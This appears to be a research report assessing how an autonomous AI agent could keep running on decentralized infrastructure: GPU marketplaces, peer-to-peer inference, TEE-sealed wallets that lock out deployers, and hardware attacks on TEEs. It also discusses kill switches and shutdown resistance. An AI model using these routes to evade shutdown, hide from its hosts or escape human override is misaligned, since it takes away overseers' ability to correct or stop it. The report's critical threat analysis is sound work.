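Token holders can also change the marketplace's rules. According to Blockworks' *Akash Network Token Transparency Filing*, they vote on upgrades and economic settings, while Overclock Labs coordinates development. Voting on the upgrade that introduced ACT ended on 13 March 2026, and the upgrade took effect ten days later. In November, Akash Network's *Akash Announces Migration to Solana* (2026) confirmed that the marketplace would move to another blockchain over 24 months, after 97% of the vote went in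 favour. Token holders could in principle adopt customer checks the same way, although those who value open access would have reason to vote against them.

### How many GPUs there are

Akash is small, with an average of 58 active providers in the first quarter of 2026, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, a summary of a report by the research company Messari. Customers were using 84 of the 334 GPUs offered, or about 25%, although the summary puts utilization at 33.7%. The number of available GPUs had fallen by more than half since the previous quarter.

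The end of a subsidy may explain some of the fall. Overclock Labs said in *PIP3.5*, a funding proposal from early 2026, that it had brought more than 1,100 high-end GPUs to Akash through incentive programmes, and that several of the contracts were about to expire. It asked for $789,768 from a community fund, mainly to keep 120 of these GPUs for another year: 24 H100s, 64 newer H200s and 32 older A100s. So although Akash is a marketplace of independent providers, much of its best hardware depended on one company's contracts.

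The GPUs were busier in 2025. Overclock Labs reports average utilization of 57% to 62% for these three models between December 2024 and November 2025, with peaks above 95%. Akash Network gives a similar average of 60% for 2025 across more than 1,000 GPUs.

Some unused GPUs may not be available to rent in practice. In *Akash Network*, a review for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report that they could not get a single H200 or H100, then waited a few hours for an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, without a bid. They concluded that Akash was "basically not ready for any workloads". This was only one trial, and other customers opened 43,540 leases in the first quarter of 2026. But Overclock Labs acknowledges that customers often see plenty of "available" GPUs, place an order and get no bids. Its solution is to show customers only the providers that would bid.

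Customers also have to trust the provider's description of the hardware. Akash providers publish details of their own GPUs, location and network speed. Customers can restrict an order to providers that have passed a security audit, and Akash Network lists suspiciously low prices as a warning sign. If a provider advertised an H100 but supplied a card with less memory, the customer would soon find out because a large model would fail to load. A card with enough memory but a slower processor would be harder to detect, because a busy network or badly configured software can also make a model slow.

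DePIN marketplaces compete mainly on price. Allen and colleagues cite advertised savings of 50% to 70% on Theta and 70% to 85% on Akash compared with Amazon's cloud. The savings over specialist clouds may be much smaller. Overclock Labs budgeted $1.50 an hour for H100s on one-year contracts, only about 12% less than the $1.70 that SemiAnalysis gives for October 2025. The $1.50 is a planned expense rather than a retail price, but it suggests that the large savings partly reflect Amazon's high prices.

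New sources of supply could ease the shortage. In February 2026, Akash began early access to Homenode, which lets people rent out GPUs in their homes. These are mostly consumer cards, with far too little memory to hold a large model alone. Overclock Labs' *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute* (2026) announced contracts that would let customers secure GPU capacity in advance.

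The shortage matters much less to an agent that doesn't run its own model, because its framework and files need only ordinary processors. In the first quarter, customers used 2,420 of the 11,690 virtual processors available on Akash. Lease revenue was $253,250 across an average of 583 active leases, or about $4.80 a day per lease. In March 2026, Akash introduced one-click deployment for agents such as OpenClaw, according to TokenPost.

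### Running the weights or buying the output

The amount of hardware a model needs depends largely on memory. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 GB at one byte each. A standard server with eight H100s, each with 80 GB of memory, has 640 GB, which is slightly too little. Two servers have 1,280 GB, which leaves room for the text the model is working on. Allen and colleagues therefore say that 16 H100s can serve the model.

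At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, 16 GPUs cost 16 × 2 × 24 = $768 a day. At the March 2026 price of $2.35, they cost $902 a day, but that price requires a one-year contract, which comes to about $329,000. A newer model with a trillion parameters would cost the same if it also used one byte per parameter, because its 1,000 GB of weights would fit on the same 16 GPUs. A model small enough for one of Akamai's 96 GB cards would cost $72 a day, but would probably be less capable.

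Running DeepSeek-R1 would be a very large job for Akash, taking 16 of the 24 H100s that Overclock Labs wanted to keep. At $902 a day, one customer would pay about $81,000 a quarter, nearly a third of what Akash earned from all its leases in the first quarter of 2026. The two servers would also need a fast connection between them, but Allen and colleagues note that machines on DePIN networks generally communicate over the public internet.

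Allen and colleagues warn that the price of a GPU-hour can be misleading for this reason, and that tokens per dollar is a better measure. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Eight of Akamai's 96 GB cards, for example, would have enough memory for DeepSeek-R1 and cost $576 a day. But they are slower than H100s, so each token might not be cheaper.

The alternative is to pay a company that already runs the model. These companies charge by the million tokens, usually with a lower price for text the model reads than for text it writes. To find the volume at which renting 16 H100s becomes cheaper, divide the daily rent by the average price per million tokens. The following prices are illustrative:

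| Average price per million tokens | Daily volume at which renting becomes cheaper | Speed needed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 1.8 billion tokens | 20,900 tokens per second |
| $1 | 902 million tokens | 10,400 tokens per second |
| $3 | 301 million tokens | 3,500 tokens per second |

These are very large volumes for one customer. AkashML, Akash's own model service, sold 1.7 billion tokens a day through the marketplace OpenRouter, according to *Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026). At $1 per million tokens, an agent would need more than half that volume to justify renting the GPUs.

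The GPUs also have to be fast enough to reach the break-even volume. If the 16 H100s could process only 5,000 tokens per second, they would handle at most 432 million a day, at a cost of at least $2.09 per million. Renting would then always cost more than buying tokens at $1 per million. The agent also pays rent while it waits for a web page or a customer's reply, whereas a token seller charges only for input and output tokens.

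Agents use far more tokens than people chatting with a model, because the framework resends the instructions and recent history at each step. An agent that sent 30,000 tokens every 20 seconds would use about 130 million a day. At $1 per million, that would cost $130, or less with the discount many sellers give for repeated text. Some models are much cheaper. Qu and colleagues cite a reported operating cost of about $1 an hour for MiniMax M2.5, another open model, under certain configurations. At that rate, running about 38 agents around the clock would cost as much as renting 16 H100s. This is a rough comparison between two different models, but it suggests that running a large model makes financial sense for a big group of agents, not for one.

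An agent may accept slower service than other customers would. Allen and colleagues consider DePIN networks most promising for work that can tolerate delay, such as reviewing documents. An agent working alone has no person waiting for its replies, so it could use a slow provider if the price was low enough, provided it still finished its work in time to pay the next bill.

### The price of depending on a seller

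Some services already sell AI model tokens for cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter and AI/ML API among them. Hu and Long write that Venice.ai sells the output of open models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account, but they offer this as background to a speculative design project and do not test it.

The agent gives up privacy for the lower cost. A model service can normally read everything its customers send, which for an agent can include its instructions, notes, the results of its last actions and any password the framework has put in the text. A seller that kept these requests could reconstruct most of what the agent had been doing. Some services promise not to keep them, and sealed hardware is meant to prevent the operator from reading them.

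The seller can also control what the agent gets back by screening requests with a second program, adding its own instructions or blocking an answer. It can replace the model with a cheaper version, which might make the agent worse at its work for no obvious reason. If the seller closes the account, the agent stops altogether, even if it still has funds.

Reselling gives more companies the power to refuse service. When a customer buys AkashML's output through OpenRouter, either company can refuse the request, and the owner of the GPUs can stop serving the model.

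It is less certain that sellers would use this power against a rogue agent. They handle huge numbers of requests, and an agent doing paid translation would look much like any other customer. A single refusal also achieves less when a model's weights are open, because several companies can offer the model and the agent needs only one of them to accept it. An agent barred by the maker of a closed model may lose access to that model altogether.

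An agent that ran its own copy of the model weights on rented GPUs would avoid an inference provider's filters, but the GPUs' owner could still end the rental and might be able to inspect what is running on them.

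## Running one model across many people's machines

An agent that rents a GPU server depends on the server's owner. Peer-to-peer inference spreads that dependence across several owners by running pieces of one model on their different machines. Nobody has to own a server large enough for the whole model, and some of the machines could be gaming computers. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known system of this kind, which lets volunteers jointly run models too large for any one of their computers.

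### How a token makes the trip

A large language model consists of dozens of layers that process text in a fixed order. Each layer receives a list of numbers for every token, does its calculation and produces a new list for the next layer. These lists are called activations. Petals gives each participating server a run of consecutive layers, and produces a token as follows:

1. The user's machine, called the client, converts the latest token into a list of numbers, using a small part of the model that it stores itself.
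2. The client sends the list to the server that holds the first layers.
3. That server runs its layers and passes the activations to the server that holds the next ones, and so on down the chain.
4. The last server returns its activations to the client, which works out how likely each possible next token is and picks one.
5. The client starts again with the new token.

The activations that machines send each other are small, at about 24 kilobytes per token for a model with 175 billion parameters. A home connection of 100 megabits per second can send that in about two milliseconds. The delay comes mainly from the distance between machines and the number of trips between them. Each token depends on the one before it, so every new token requires another pass through the whole chain of machines.

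Data centres often split each layer among several GPUs that work on it at the same time. This is impractical over the internet, because the GPUs have to combine their results about twice per layer. *PipeAxes* (2026) calculates that, with a round trip of 30 milliseconds between machines, these exchanges would add 2.2 to 3.8 seconds per token for models with 36 to 64 layers. If each machine holds whole layers instead, it passes data to the next machine only after finishing all of its own layers.

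### Finding peers and replacing them

Petals servers announce their layers and speed in a distributed hash table, a lookup table that the participating machines maintain together, instead of in a central directory (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023, *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*). A new server reads the table and takes the layers where it would speed up the network most. The client measures its delay to different servers and looks for the fastest chain that covers every layer.

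Each layer also needs some of its own results from earlier tokens. Servers keep these in an attention cache to avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, and each server stores the cache only for its own layers. For Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, *PipeAxes* gives a cache size of 256 kilobytes per token, so an agent's 30,000-token history would take up 7.9 GB. Sending a cache of about that size over a 250-megabit-per-second connection takes more than four minutes.

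When a server disconnects, its cache is lost. The Petals client keeps a copy of every input to each server so that it can recover. It finds another server that holds the same layers and sends it the saved inputs, which the new server uses to rebuild the cache.

In 2023, Borzunov and colleagues tested how Petals handles failures by simulating them on a small model split among four GPUs. When one transfer in a thousand failed, its speed over 1,024 tokens fell from 10.7 to 7.8 tokens per second, while a system that restarted from the beginning after each failure slowed from 15.5 to 0.5. When one transfer in a hundred failed, Petals ran at 2.2 tokens per second, and the restarting system did not finish within an hour.

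If a server leaves, the agent is delayed but can continue as long as another server holds the same layers. Petals has no similar protection against losing the client, which holds the saved inputs and picks every token. An agent's client would normally also run the framework and hold the keys.

### A trillion parameters on home GPUs

A model with one trillion parameters takes up 500 GB if each parameter uses 4 bits, or half a byte. A good consumer graphics card has 24 GB of memory, so the weights alone need 21 cards (500 ÷ 24 ≈ 20.8).

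Suppose each card belongs to a different person and it takes 50 milliseconds to send activations from one to the next. If the client is beside the first card, each token requires 21 hops, including the return to the client. Those hops take 21 × 0.05 = 1.05 seconds, not counting computing time, so 10,000 tokens take 10,500 seconds, or about 2.9 hours.

Faster processors would not shorten the hops, but using fewer and larger machines would reduce their number:

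| Hardware at each location | Locations needed | Network delay per token | Delay for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 24 GB card | 21 | 1.05 seconds | 2.9 hours |
| One 80 GB card | 7 | 0.35 seconds | 58 minutes |
| Eight 24 GB cards | 3 | 0.15 seconds | 25 minutes |
| Eight 80 GB cards | 1 | None between locations | None between locations |

The last row is an ordinary server with eight H100s. At 4 bits per parameter, the model fits on one such server instead of two, but it may lose some quality.

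Newer systems also try to limit hops between machines. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that assigns a model's layers to GPUs in different places. The software uses as few machines as possible for each copy of the model and keeps each copy within one region, because the delay from an extra machine outweighs the benefit of sharing the calculation with it.

**Batching**, or processing several texts together, makes better use of the cards. When a chain works on one text, only one card is busy at a time and the other 20 are idle. A batch of 32 texts could produce up to 32 times as many tokens, but each text would still gain only one token per trip through the chain. This would help a group of agents, or one agent with many independent tasks, but not an agent that needs the result of one step before it can start the next.

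Memory also limits batching, because each text needs its own attention cache. If the caches were as large as Qwen3-32B's, those for 32 texts of 30,000 tokens each would take up 252 GB. The chain would then need 32 cards instead of 21, and each trip would take 1.6 seconds. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these extra hops by moving the cache to the machines' ordinary memory, which let a 30-billion-parameter model run on two GPUs instead of three.

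**Speculative decoding** reduces the number of trips. A small model on the client predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one trip and keeps the ones that pass. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites typical speedups of two to three times with no loss of quality.

*Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (2025), from the decentralized AI company Gradient, gives a formula for the network delay saved per token: (N − 1) × t × (k − 1) ÷ k, where N is the number of machines, t is the delay between neighbours, and k is the average number of tokens accepted per trip. With 21 machines, a delay of 50 milliseconds and three accepted tokens, the saving is 20 × 50 × 2/3 = 667 milliseconds per token. If the hop back to the client also happens a third as often, the network delay for 10,000 tokens falls from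 2.9 hours to just under one hour.

Guesses also have to travel through the chain, however, and the formula leaves out the time it takes to send them. In a simplified version of Chen and colleagues' model, which ignores calculation, the time per token for each hop is:

(network delay + texts × guesses × data per token ÷ bandwidth) ÷ accepted tokens

The following example assumes a delay of 50 milliseconds, a connection of 100 megabits per second, 24 kilobytes of data per token, and 16 guesses, of which the large model accepts three:

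| Texts processed together | Time per hop without guessing | Time per hop with guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 milliseconds | 27 milliseconds |
| 32 | 113 milliseconds | 352 milliseconds |

Guessing nearly doubles the speed for one text but makes a batch of 32 about three times slower. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in tests with 32 texts, even after discarding the least promising guesses. Guessing raised total output from 104 to 117 tokens per second at 45 gigabits per second, but lowered it from 95 to 75 at 250 megabits per second. An agent working alone over home connections would therefore gain more from guessing than a large group would.

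### Measured speeds

Petals remains a useful benchmark because its developers tested large models under several network conditions. The table shows the 2023 results for short texts and how long 10,000 tokens would take at the same speed. BLOOM is an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, and Llama 2 is an open model from Meta.

| Model and hardware | Network | Tokens per second for each user | Time for 10,000 tokens |
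|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B on three 16 GB GPUs | 1 gigabit per second, round trip under 5 ms | 2.29 | 1.2 hours |
| Llama 2 70B on the same GPUs | 100 megabits per second, 100 ms round trip | 1.57 | 1.8 hours |
| BLOOM on three 80 GB GPUs | 100 megabits per second, 100 ms round trip | 1.23 | 2.3 hours |
| BLOOM on 14 servers in Europe and North America | Real internet connections | 0.83 | 3.3 hours |
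| BLOOM on ten 24 GB GPUs, with ten users at once | 100 megabits per second, 100 ms round trip | 0.34 | 8.2 hours |

The 14 servers were personal machines and university computers, so they come closest to strangers pooling their hardware. For somebody with one GPU, the main alternative was to keep BLOOM in ordinary memory and load its layers as needed, which would have given at most 0.18 tokens per second. Petals was several times faster, but slow compared with a server that could hold the whole model. The three 80 GB GPUs produced 2.46 tokens per second in a single server, twice as many as with a 100-millisecond round trip between them.

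Newer systems have improved on this, but mostly with smaller models and better connections. In April 2026, Chen and colleagues ran LLaMA-30B on three GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada. Their system, BloomBee, produced 108 tokens per second across 32 texts, or about 3.4 for each text. Petals produced 89 in total on the same machines, so almost four years of development had raised the speed by only about a fifth in this test. The gain reached 76% on very slow connections.

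Tong and colleagues tested Parallax with Qwen3-32B on seven machines with consumer GPUs. In the best case, Parallax completed 0.40 requests per second, against 0.11 for the earlier system HexGen. They write of "volunteer nodes", but they had set up the machines themselves in data centres, with an average delay of only 10 milliseconds. Home computers on different continents would have longer delays and would disconnect more often.

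*Trust-Aware Routing for Distributed Generative AI Inference at the Edge* (2026) proposes a method for routing requests across unreliable machines. The method averaged 2.4 seconds per token when generating 50 tokens, compared with 4.8 seconds for a naive method. Choosing the route with the lowest expected delay took 3.5 seconds per token, because most of the requests that succeeded happened to go through slower but more stable machines.

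These systems are hard to rank by speed because researchers tested them with different models, batch sizes and networks, and some did not compare their system with the others. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026), for example, leaves out comparisons with Petals and Parallax because those systems run on different hardware. None of the tests used a model with close to a trillion parameters.

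### Networks that keep the model whole

In a "decentralized inference" network, many operators can each run a complete copy of a model on their own hardware, rather than splitting the model between them. The network then routes each request to an operator. An Akash lease is similar, because a single provider runs the customer's job.

*Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network* (Nair and Saini, 2026) proposes a design of this type with no central coordinator. Each machine estimates which texts its peers have recently processed, then forwards a new request to the peer whose attention cache probably matches the most text from the start of the request. A wrong estimate wastes some work but doesn't change the answer. In simulations, the method reduced delays when communication was fast and many requests began with the same text, but slow connections and overloaded machines limited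 the benefit.

This could suit an agent well, because its framework resends much of the same text at every step. A request also crosses the network once instead of once per token. But the machine that handles the request needs enough memory for the whole model, and its owner is in the same position as any other model seller. Each answer comes from a single operator, and the network is decentralized in that the agent can switch to another one.

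### Checking what strangers ran

A user of somebody else's GPU also needs to know that it ran the right model. In 2022, Borzunov and colleagues warned that servers could return false results, either to influence other people's output or to earn rewards without doing the work. This is a particular risk for an agent, because a false answer could lead it to send money to the wrong address with no person checking.

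Some cheating would be hard to notice. An operator could halve the memory a model needs by storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16. When Borzunov and colleagues made this change to two models, the average score on three tests went from 75.3 to 74.9 for one and from 70.1 to 70.3 for the other. A customer who had paid for the 16-bit version could not tell from scores this close that they were getting the 8-bit one.

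The simplest check is to have two operators do the same work and compare the results. This doubles the computation, and a disagreement doesn't show which operator was wrong. A third operator can settle the disagreement, but this triples the original computation, and the check still fails if one person secretly controls most of the machines.

Spot checks are cheaper. A user who repeats a random 2% of requests pays about 2% more and, over 100 requests, has an 87% chance of catching a server that always cheats. If the server cheats on only one request in ten, the same chance takes about 1,000 requests. In a chain, the user can check one server at a time by sending the same activations to another that holds the same layers. However, different types of GPU can round the same calculation slightly differently, so the check has to tolerate small differences, and a careful cheater could keep its changes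 small enough to pass.

Catching a cheating server achieves little if the server can rejoin under a new name. Borzunov and colleagues suggested having servers deposit points as a pledge and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each input and output. Anyone who had the inputs could repeat the calculation, and would receive the deposit if a trusted third party confirmed a mismatch. If cheating on a request saves a server one cent and users check 2% of requests, cheating is unprofitable only if the deposit is worth more than 50 cents. The proposal needs an authority to judge disputes, which a decentralized network would otherwise lack.

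An operator can also supply a cryptographic proof that its output came from a particular program and input. Allen and colleagues note that checking such a proof typically takes much less computation than repeating the calculation. For a large language model, however, the operator needs far more computation to create the proof than to produce the answer. Sealed hardware, in which the processor certifies which program it ran, is a less computationally demanding alternative.

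### Many machines or one server

Allen and colleagues think DePIN networks suit inference without tight time limits, such as research tools that can take up to 30 minutes to respond. This view fits the whole-model networks best, since the chain of 21 cards would write only about 1,700 tokens, or roughly 1,300 words, in 30 minutes.

They also complain that the industry has focused on showing that decentralized AI is possible, and call for direct cost comparisons with centralized services. For networks that rent out GPUs, they recommend independent measurements and published figures for the bandwidth between machines.

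A rough cost comparison is still possible. Chen and colleagues assume that a consumer GPU costs $0.56 an hour, so the 21 cards cost $11.76 an hour. They produce at most 3,430 tokens an hour for a single text, which works out to at least $3.43 per thousand tokens. Eight H100s at $2 each cost $16 an hour. In 2022, Borzunov and colleagues measured about 4 tokens per second for BLOOM on eight A100s, an older GPU. At that speed, the H100 server would cost about $1.11 per thousand tokens, though newer hardware and software should lower that cost. A company that sells tokens at $1 per million would charge a tenth of a cent per thousand.

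Speculative decoding could lower the chain's cost to about the server's level, but the server can use it too. Both can also use batching, and the eight A100s produced about 100 tokens per second when they processed 32 texts together.

A rogue agent might accept a higher price to avoid depending on one owner. A chain offers some protection, because an owner who disconnects takes away only some of the layers. But the agent would need 21 willing owners at once. If machines stayed online for a day on average, two or three would leave during the 2.9 hours it takes to write 10,000 tokens. The chain also doesn't hide the agent's work. Borzunov and colleagues warn that whoever runs the first layers can reconstruct the text from the activations. Shutting down the client would also stop the agent, however many people were running its model.

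An agent using open weights can get much of the same protection by moving between operators that each run the whole model, which avoids the delay between layers. An agent that could pay for a suitable server, or for a model service's tokens, would have little reason to split the model across a chain of machines.

A chain makes more sense for an agent that can find only small, scattered GPUs, or one that has no money. Petals does not require its users to contribute hardware, so an agent could in principle run on volunteers' machines for free. Enough volunteers would have to host the model it needed, and it would share their capacity with other users. Borzunov and colleagues suggested giving priority to people who contribute GPUs, so an agent with no hardware of its own would have to wait behind them.

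## Sealed hardware and what a host can still do

At least one machine has to run an agent's framework and hold its keys, however the agent gets its model's output. The machine's owner, called the host, can normally read the agent's memory, change its instructions and switch it off. A defence against one of these powers may not protect against the others. Security specialists call the three protections confidentiality (the host cannot read a program's data), integrity (the host cannot tamper with the program) and availability (the host cannot stop it).

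Allen and colleagues explain that different kinds of trusted computer provide different combinations of these protections. A blockchain offers integrity and availability but does not normally keep anything secret. A trusted execution environment (TEE), the sealed area of a processor where builders hope to keep agents' keys, offers confidentiality and integrity but not availability, because the host can still turn off the power.

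### A wallet that its deployer cannot open

A TEE keeps a program's code and data out of reach of everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Intel's SGX seals a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP seal a whole virtual machine, which suits an agent better because its framework, tools and files all fit inside. The processor encrypts the sealed program's memory, so an administrator who copies it gets unreadable data.

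Encryption alone does not show which program is running inside the sealed hardware, so the processor also computes a hash of the code as it loads, called a measurement. Changing a single character of the code produces a completely different measurement. On request, the processor issues an attestation, a signed statement of the measurement. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes attestation as a way to show that a machine ran the code its customer wanted.

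An agent can use these functions to hold a wallet that even its deployer cannot open:

1. The deployer publishes the agent's code and rents a machine with a TEE.
2. The processor loads the code into encrypted memory and measures it.
3. The code generates the wallet's private key inside the TEE. It contains no command that would reveal the key.
4. The processor signs an attestation that includes the measurement and the wallet's address.
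5. Anyone thinking of sending the agent money checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, then compares the measurement with that of the published code.
6. A key service keeps a protected backup of the key. If the agent has to restart elsewhere, the service releases the key only to a TEE with the expected measurement.

The same method works for passwords. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) quotes a developer whose agent runs entirely in a TEE and posts on Twitter by itself. The developer has no access to the agent's email or Twitter account.

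How well this locks out the deployer depends on who can approve a new version of the code, since a deployer with that right could approve one that prints the key. The developer's own key service can require updates to be approved with one person's key, by several people jointly, or by a vote of an online organisation's members. If the deployer holds the only key needed, they would still control an agent that outsiders might take for self-sovereign, so a careful depositor has to check the update rule as well as the measurement.

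A correct measurement also doesn't mean the agent will behave sensibly. The same developer described how strangers filled an agent's Twitter feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent believed it owned the token. A TEE cannot prevent this, because the agent's own code reads and saves the posts.

### Sealing the model as well

Sealing the agent's framework gives limited protection if the model runs outside the sealed hardware. Public weights don't need to be hidden, but the model's host, like any seller of model output, could read the text the agent sends. The host might also alter the model's replies to get the agent to sign away its money, without seeing the wallet key.

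GPU confidential computing extends the seal to the graphics processor. The GPU provides its own attestation, which the sealed program on the main processor checks before sending any data over an encrypted link. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists the first Nvidia H100s with this feature in 2023 and Google's announcement of a cloud service based on them in May 2025. The home graphics cards that might make up a peer-to-peer chain generally lack this feature.

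If an agent on sealed hardware buys its output from a model company, that part of its operation is not sealed unless the company also uses sealed GPUs. Hu and colleagues interviewed one manager who said that agents marketed as decentralized usually run their models and much of their logic on centralized platforms.

### Why people lock themselves out

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience deploying such agents, mostly developers and founders, and analysed ten recorded talks. They found participants through direct outreach and referrals, so the study is better evidence of what motivates enthusiasts than of how many people share their views.

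The main motive was trust. Whoever can open the wallet of an agent that manages other people's money can steal that money, and cryptocurrency has a long history of founders who sold their holdings and left other buyers with the losses. One participant said people trust these agents because "private keys are held by agents, not humans". Another asked how depositors could otherwise know that nobody had built in a back door. These are good reasons to seal the keys but weaker reasons to trust the agent's decisions. One participant believed that AIs won't trick people as humans do, which is hard to reconcile with the research on deceptive models that Hu and colleagues cite.

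Sealing also has many ordinary uses. Banks and hospitals can process private records on rented machines without showing them to the cloud company. Allen and colleagues note that nearly half of Ethereum's blocks come from builders that use trusted computing. A sealed store for keys would improve security for an agent like OpenClaw, whose configuration file can expose every credential it uses.

Hu and Long describe an agent that carries out its owner's will after the owner dies. A human executor can refuse, as Max Brod did when Franz Kafka asked him to burn his manuscripts. A sealed agent would follow the will regardless, which protects the dead person's wishes but removes the human judgement that saved *The Trial*. Their project has never activated an agent, but its design includes a procedure for ending one, which the owner agrees to while alive.

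A TEE does not rule out such a procedure. The sealed code could include an expiry date, a spending limit that the model cannot raise, or a rule that lets several trustees freeze the wallet together. The integrity protection would then prevent the deployer and the host from removing those limits, but somebody has to include them before launch. Hu and colleagues quote a developer who told them it is "very difficult to have a kill-switch inside a TEE", and add that building one in brings back the human control that the seal was meant to remove.

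### The power switch and the manufacturer

A host can unplug a sealed machine as easily as any other. *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) therefore lists protection against denial of service as a separate goal from confidentiality and integrity. Hyperdimensional uses the term "sovereign" only for agents whose weights are not in any single place where a person could shut them down, so an agent on one sealed server would not qualify.

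To survive losing its host, the agent needs a recent encrypted copy of its state stored elsewhere, a working key service, and another host with a suitable processor. It also needs something outside the failed machine to detect the failure and start the new copy, because the agent cannot rent a new host once it has stopped. Without a backup of the key, the seal makes an outage worse, because neither the agent nor its deployer can ever spend the money left in the wallet.

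A host can also interfere by restarting the agent from an old copy of its state, so that it forgets a recent warning or pays the same bill twice. Hu and Long's design tries to prevent this by recording each change to the agent's memory in a single sequence on a blockchain, which would reveal a missing or repeated step.

Sealing prevents the host from judging what it is hosting, but the host can still see that a job is sealed, how much power it uses and which internet addresses it contacts, and it can refuse sealed jobs altogether. The host may also recognise an agent that has published its code to win depositors' trust, because the published code reveals the measurement to look for. An agent that doesn't seek outside money could avoid this by keeping its code private. Sealing may also leave investigators unable to prove, after switching off one machine, that no other copy can start. The developer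 who called kill switches so difficult also made this point to Hu and colleagues.

Everyone who relies on an attestation also relies on the processor's manufacturer, because its certificates vouch for the signature. The manufacturer can revoke a processor's certificate or declare its software out of date. This doesn't stop a program that is already running, but a key service that checks for revocation will refuse to release the agent's keys when the agent next restarts. Revocation affects every customer's sealed programs on that processor, so a manufacturer might hesitate to use it against one agent. A deployer could also set up a key service that ignores revocations, but it would then release keys to machines with known security holes.

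### Attacks on the seal

Researchers have broken TEEs many times. Some attacks need only software. Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update.

Three attacks published in 2025 are harder to fix. Each requires the attacker to install a small device on the server's memory. According to Intel, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used one called WireTap to work out the contents of SGX-encrypted memory. A second team used Battering RAM to read and change SGX-protected memory at will. Both methods can expose the keys SGX uses to sign attestations. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, says the device costs less than 50 euros. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also breaks AMD's SEV-SNP.

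WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5. Using equipment that cost about $1,000, they extracted secret keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. They said some of the keys came from fully updated machines that still had trusted status (The Hacker News, 2025). According to Schneier on Security, the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel, but a host normally does already.

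A stolen attestation key lets an attacker pass off an unsealed machine as a sealed one. TEE.fail showed that it also undermines Nvidia's GPU protection, because an attacker could run AI workloads on unsealed hardware that appears sealed. If an agent's key service accepted any genuine Intel processor, an attacker with one machine's attestation key could in principle obtain the agent's wallet key, even if the agent was running in another country.

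Manufacturers never promised to withstand this kind of attack. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) points out that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical access, and SecurityWeek writes that Intel and AMD did not appear concerned about Battering RAM. Their position is reasonable for a bank that rents from a large cloud company with guarded buildings, but much less comforting for an agent on a DePIN marketplace, where the host may be a stranger with unsupervised access to the machine.

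*TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, which would require changing how processors encrypt memory. A consumer version of SGX resisted this kind of attack, but its maker discontinued it, partly because of its performance. *TEE Anchor* instead proposes that organisations endorse particular machines, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to confirm which data centre is running a sealed virtual machine. Either would make the seal easier to trust by tying it to an identifiable organisation. That organisation could turn an agent away or obey a court order to stop it, so an agent would often have to choose between a host that could break the seal and one that the authorities could find.

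The weakness could help investigators too. With physical access to the server, they might recover the wallet key and take the agent's money, whereas switching off the machine would stop only one copy of the agent.

### Resistance from infrastructure

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, argue that an agent's resistance to shutdown comes from the infrastructure it runs on rather than its intelligence. They define sovereignty narrowly, as "the practical absence of unilateral override power over a system's continued existence". By this definition, a simple rule-following program on well-protected infrastructure can be more sovereign than a highly intelligent agent on an ordinary cloud server. They call the degree of resistance "infrastructural hardness" and trace it through six layers. For each layer, the table lists their reasons and what could still stop an agent.

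| Layer | Why Hu and Rong consider it resistant | What could still stop an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cables and data centres | Redundant connections have no single point of failure | Disconnecting the building where the agent runs |
| Internet protocols | Traffic can take another route | Blocking the address of the agent or a service it needs |
| Blockchain | No single party can change or halt a contract | A stablecoin issuer freezing the agent's tokens |
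| DePIN marketplace | Many independent operators supply the hardware | The provider that runs the job closing the lease |
| TEE | Outsiders cannot read or alter the program | A power cut, a revoked certificate or a physical attack |
| Agent | It controls its own keys | An empty wallet or a fault in its own code |

Hu and Rong accept that an agent inherits protection from each layer while "remaining vulnerable to failures at any layer". The vulnerability matters more than the protection because the agent needs all six layers at once.

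They also overstate the effect of the host's inability to see inside a TEE, arguing that a DePIN operator cannot comply with orders about the content of the work it hosts. That is true of an order to stop hosting fraud, because the operator can't tell which sealed jobs are fraudulent. But if an order names a machine or a lease, the operator can shut it off without knowing what it is running.

They describe Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue tokens and create successors, as close to maximally sovereign, and write that its developers cannot terminate the agents. Yet a developer told Hu and colleagues that the TEE server stops running any agent whose market value falls for two weeks. The developers wrote this rule, even if they may have no say over an individual agent once it is in force.

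The argument is stronger for an agent with copies on several hosts and a key service that no single party runs. One host could then end a copy but not the agent, which satisfies the definition in Hu and Rong's *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (2026). Their account of responsibility also withstands the objections. The cable company, the marketplace, the hardware owner and the chip maker can each say, with some justification, that they neither knew what the agent was doing nor controlled it, so its victims may have no one to sue even if the agent is easy to switch off. Hu and Rong call this a "governance vacuum", in which partial decentralization at several layers produces a system that nobody is clearly answerable for.

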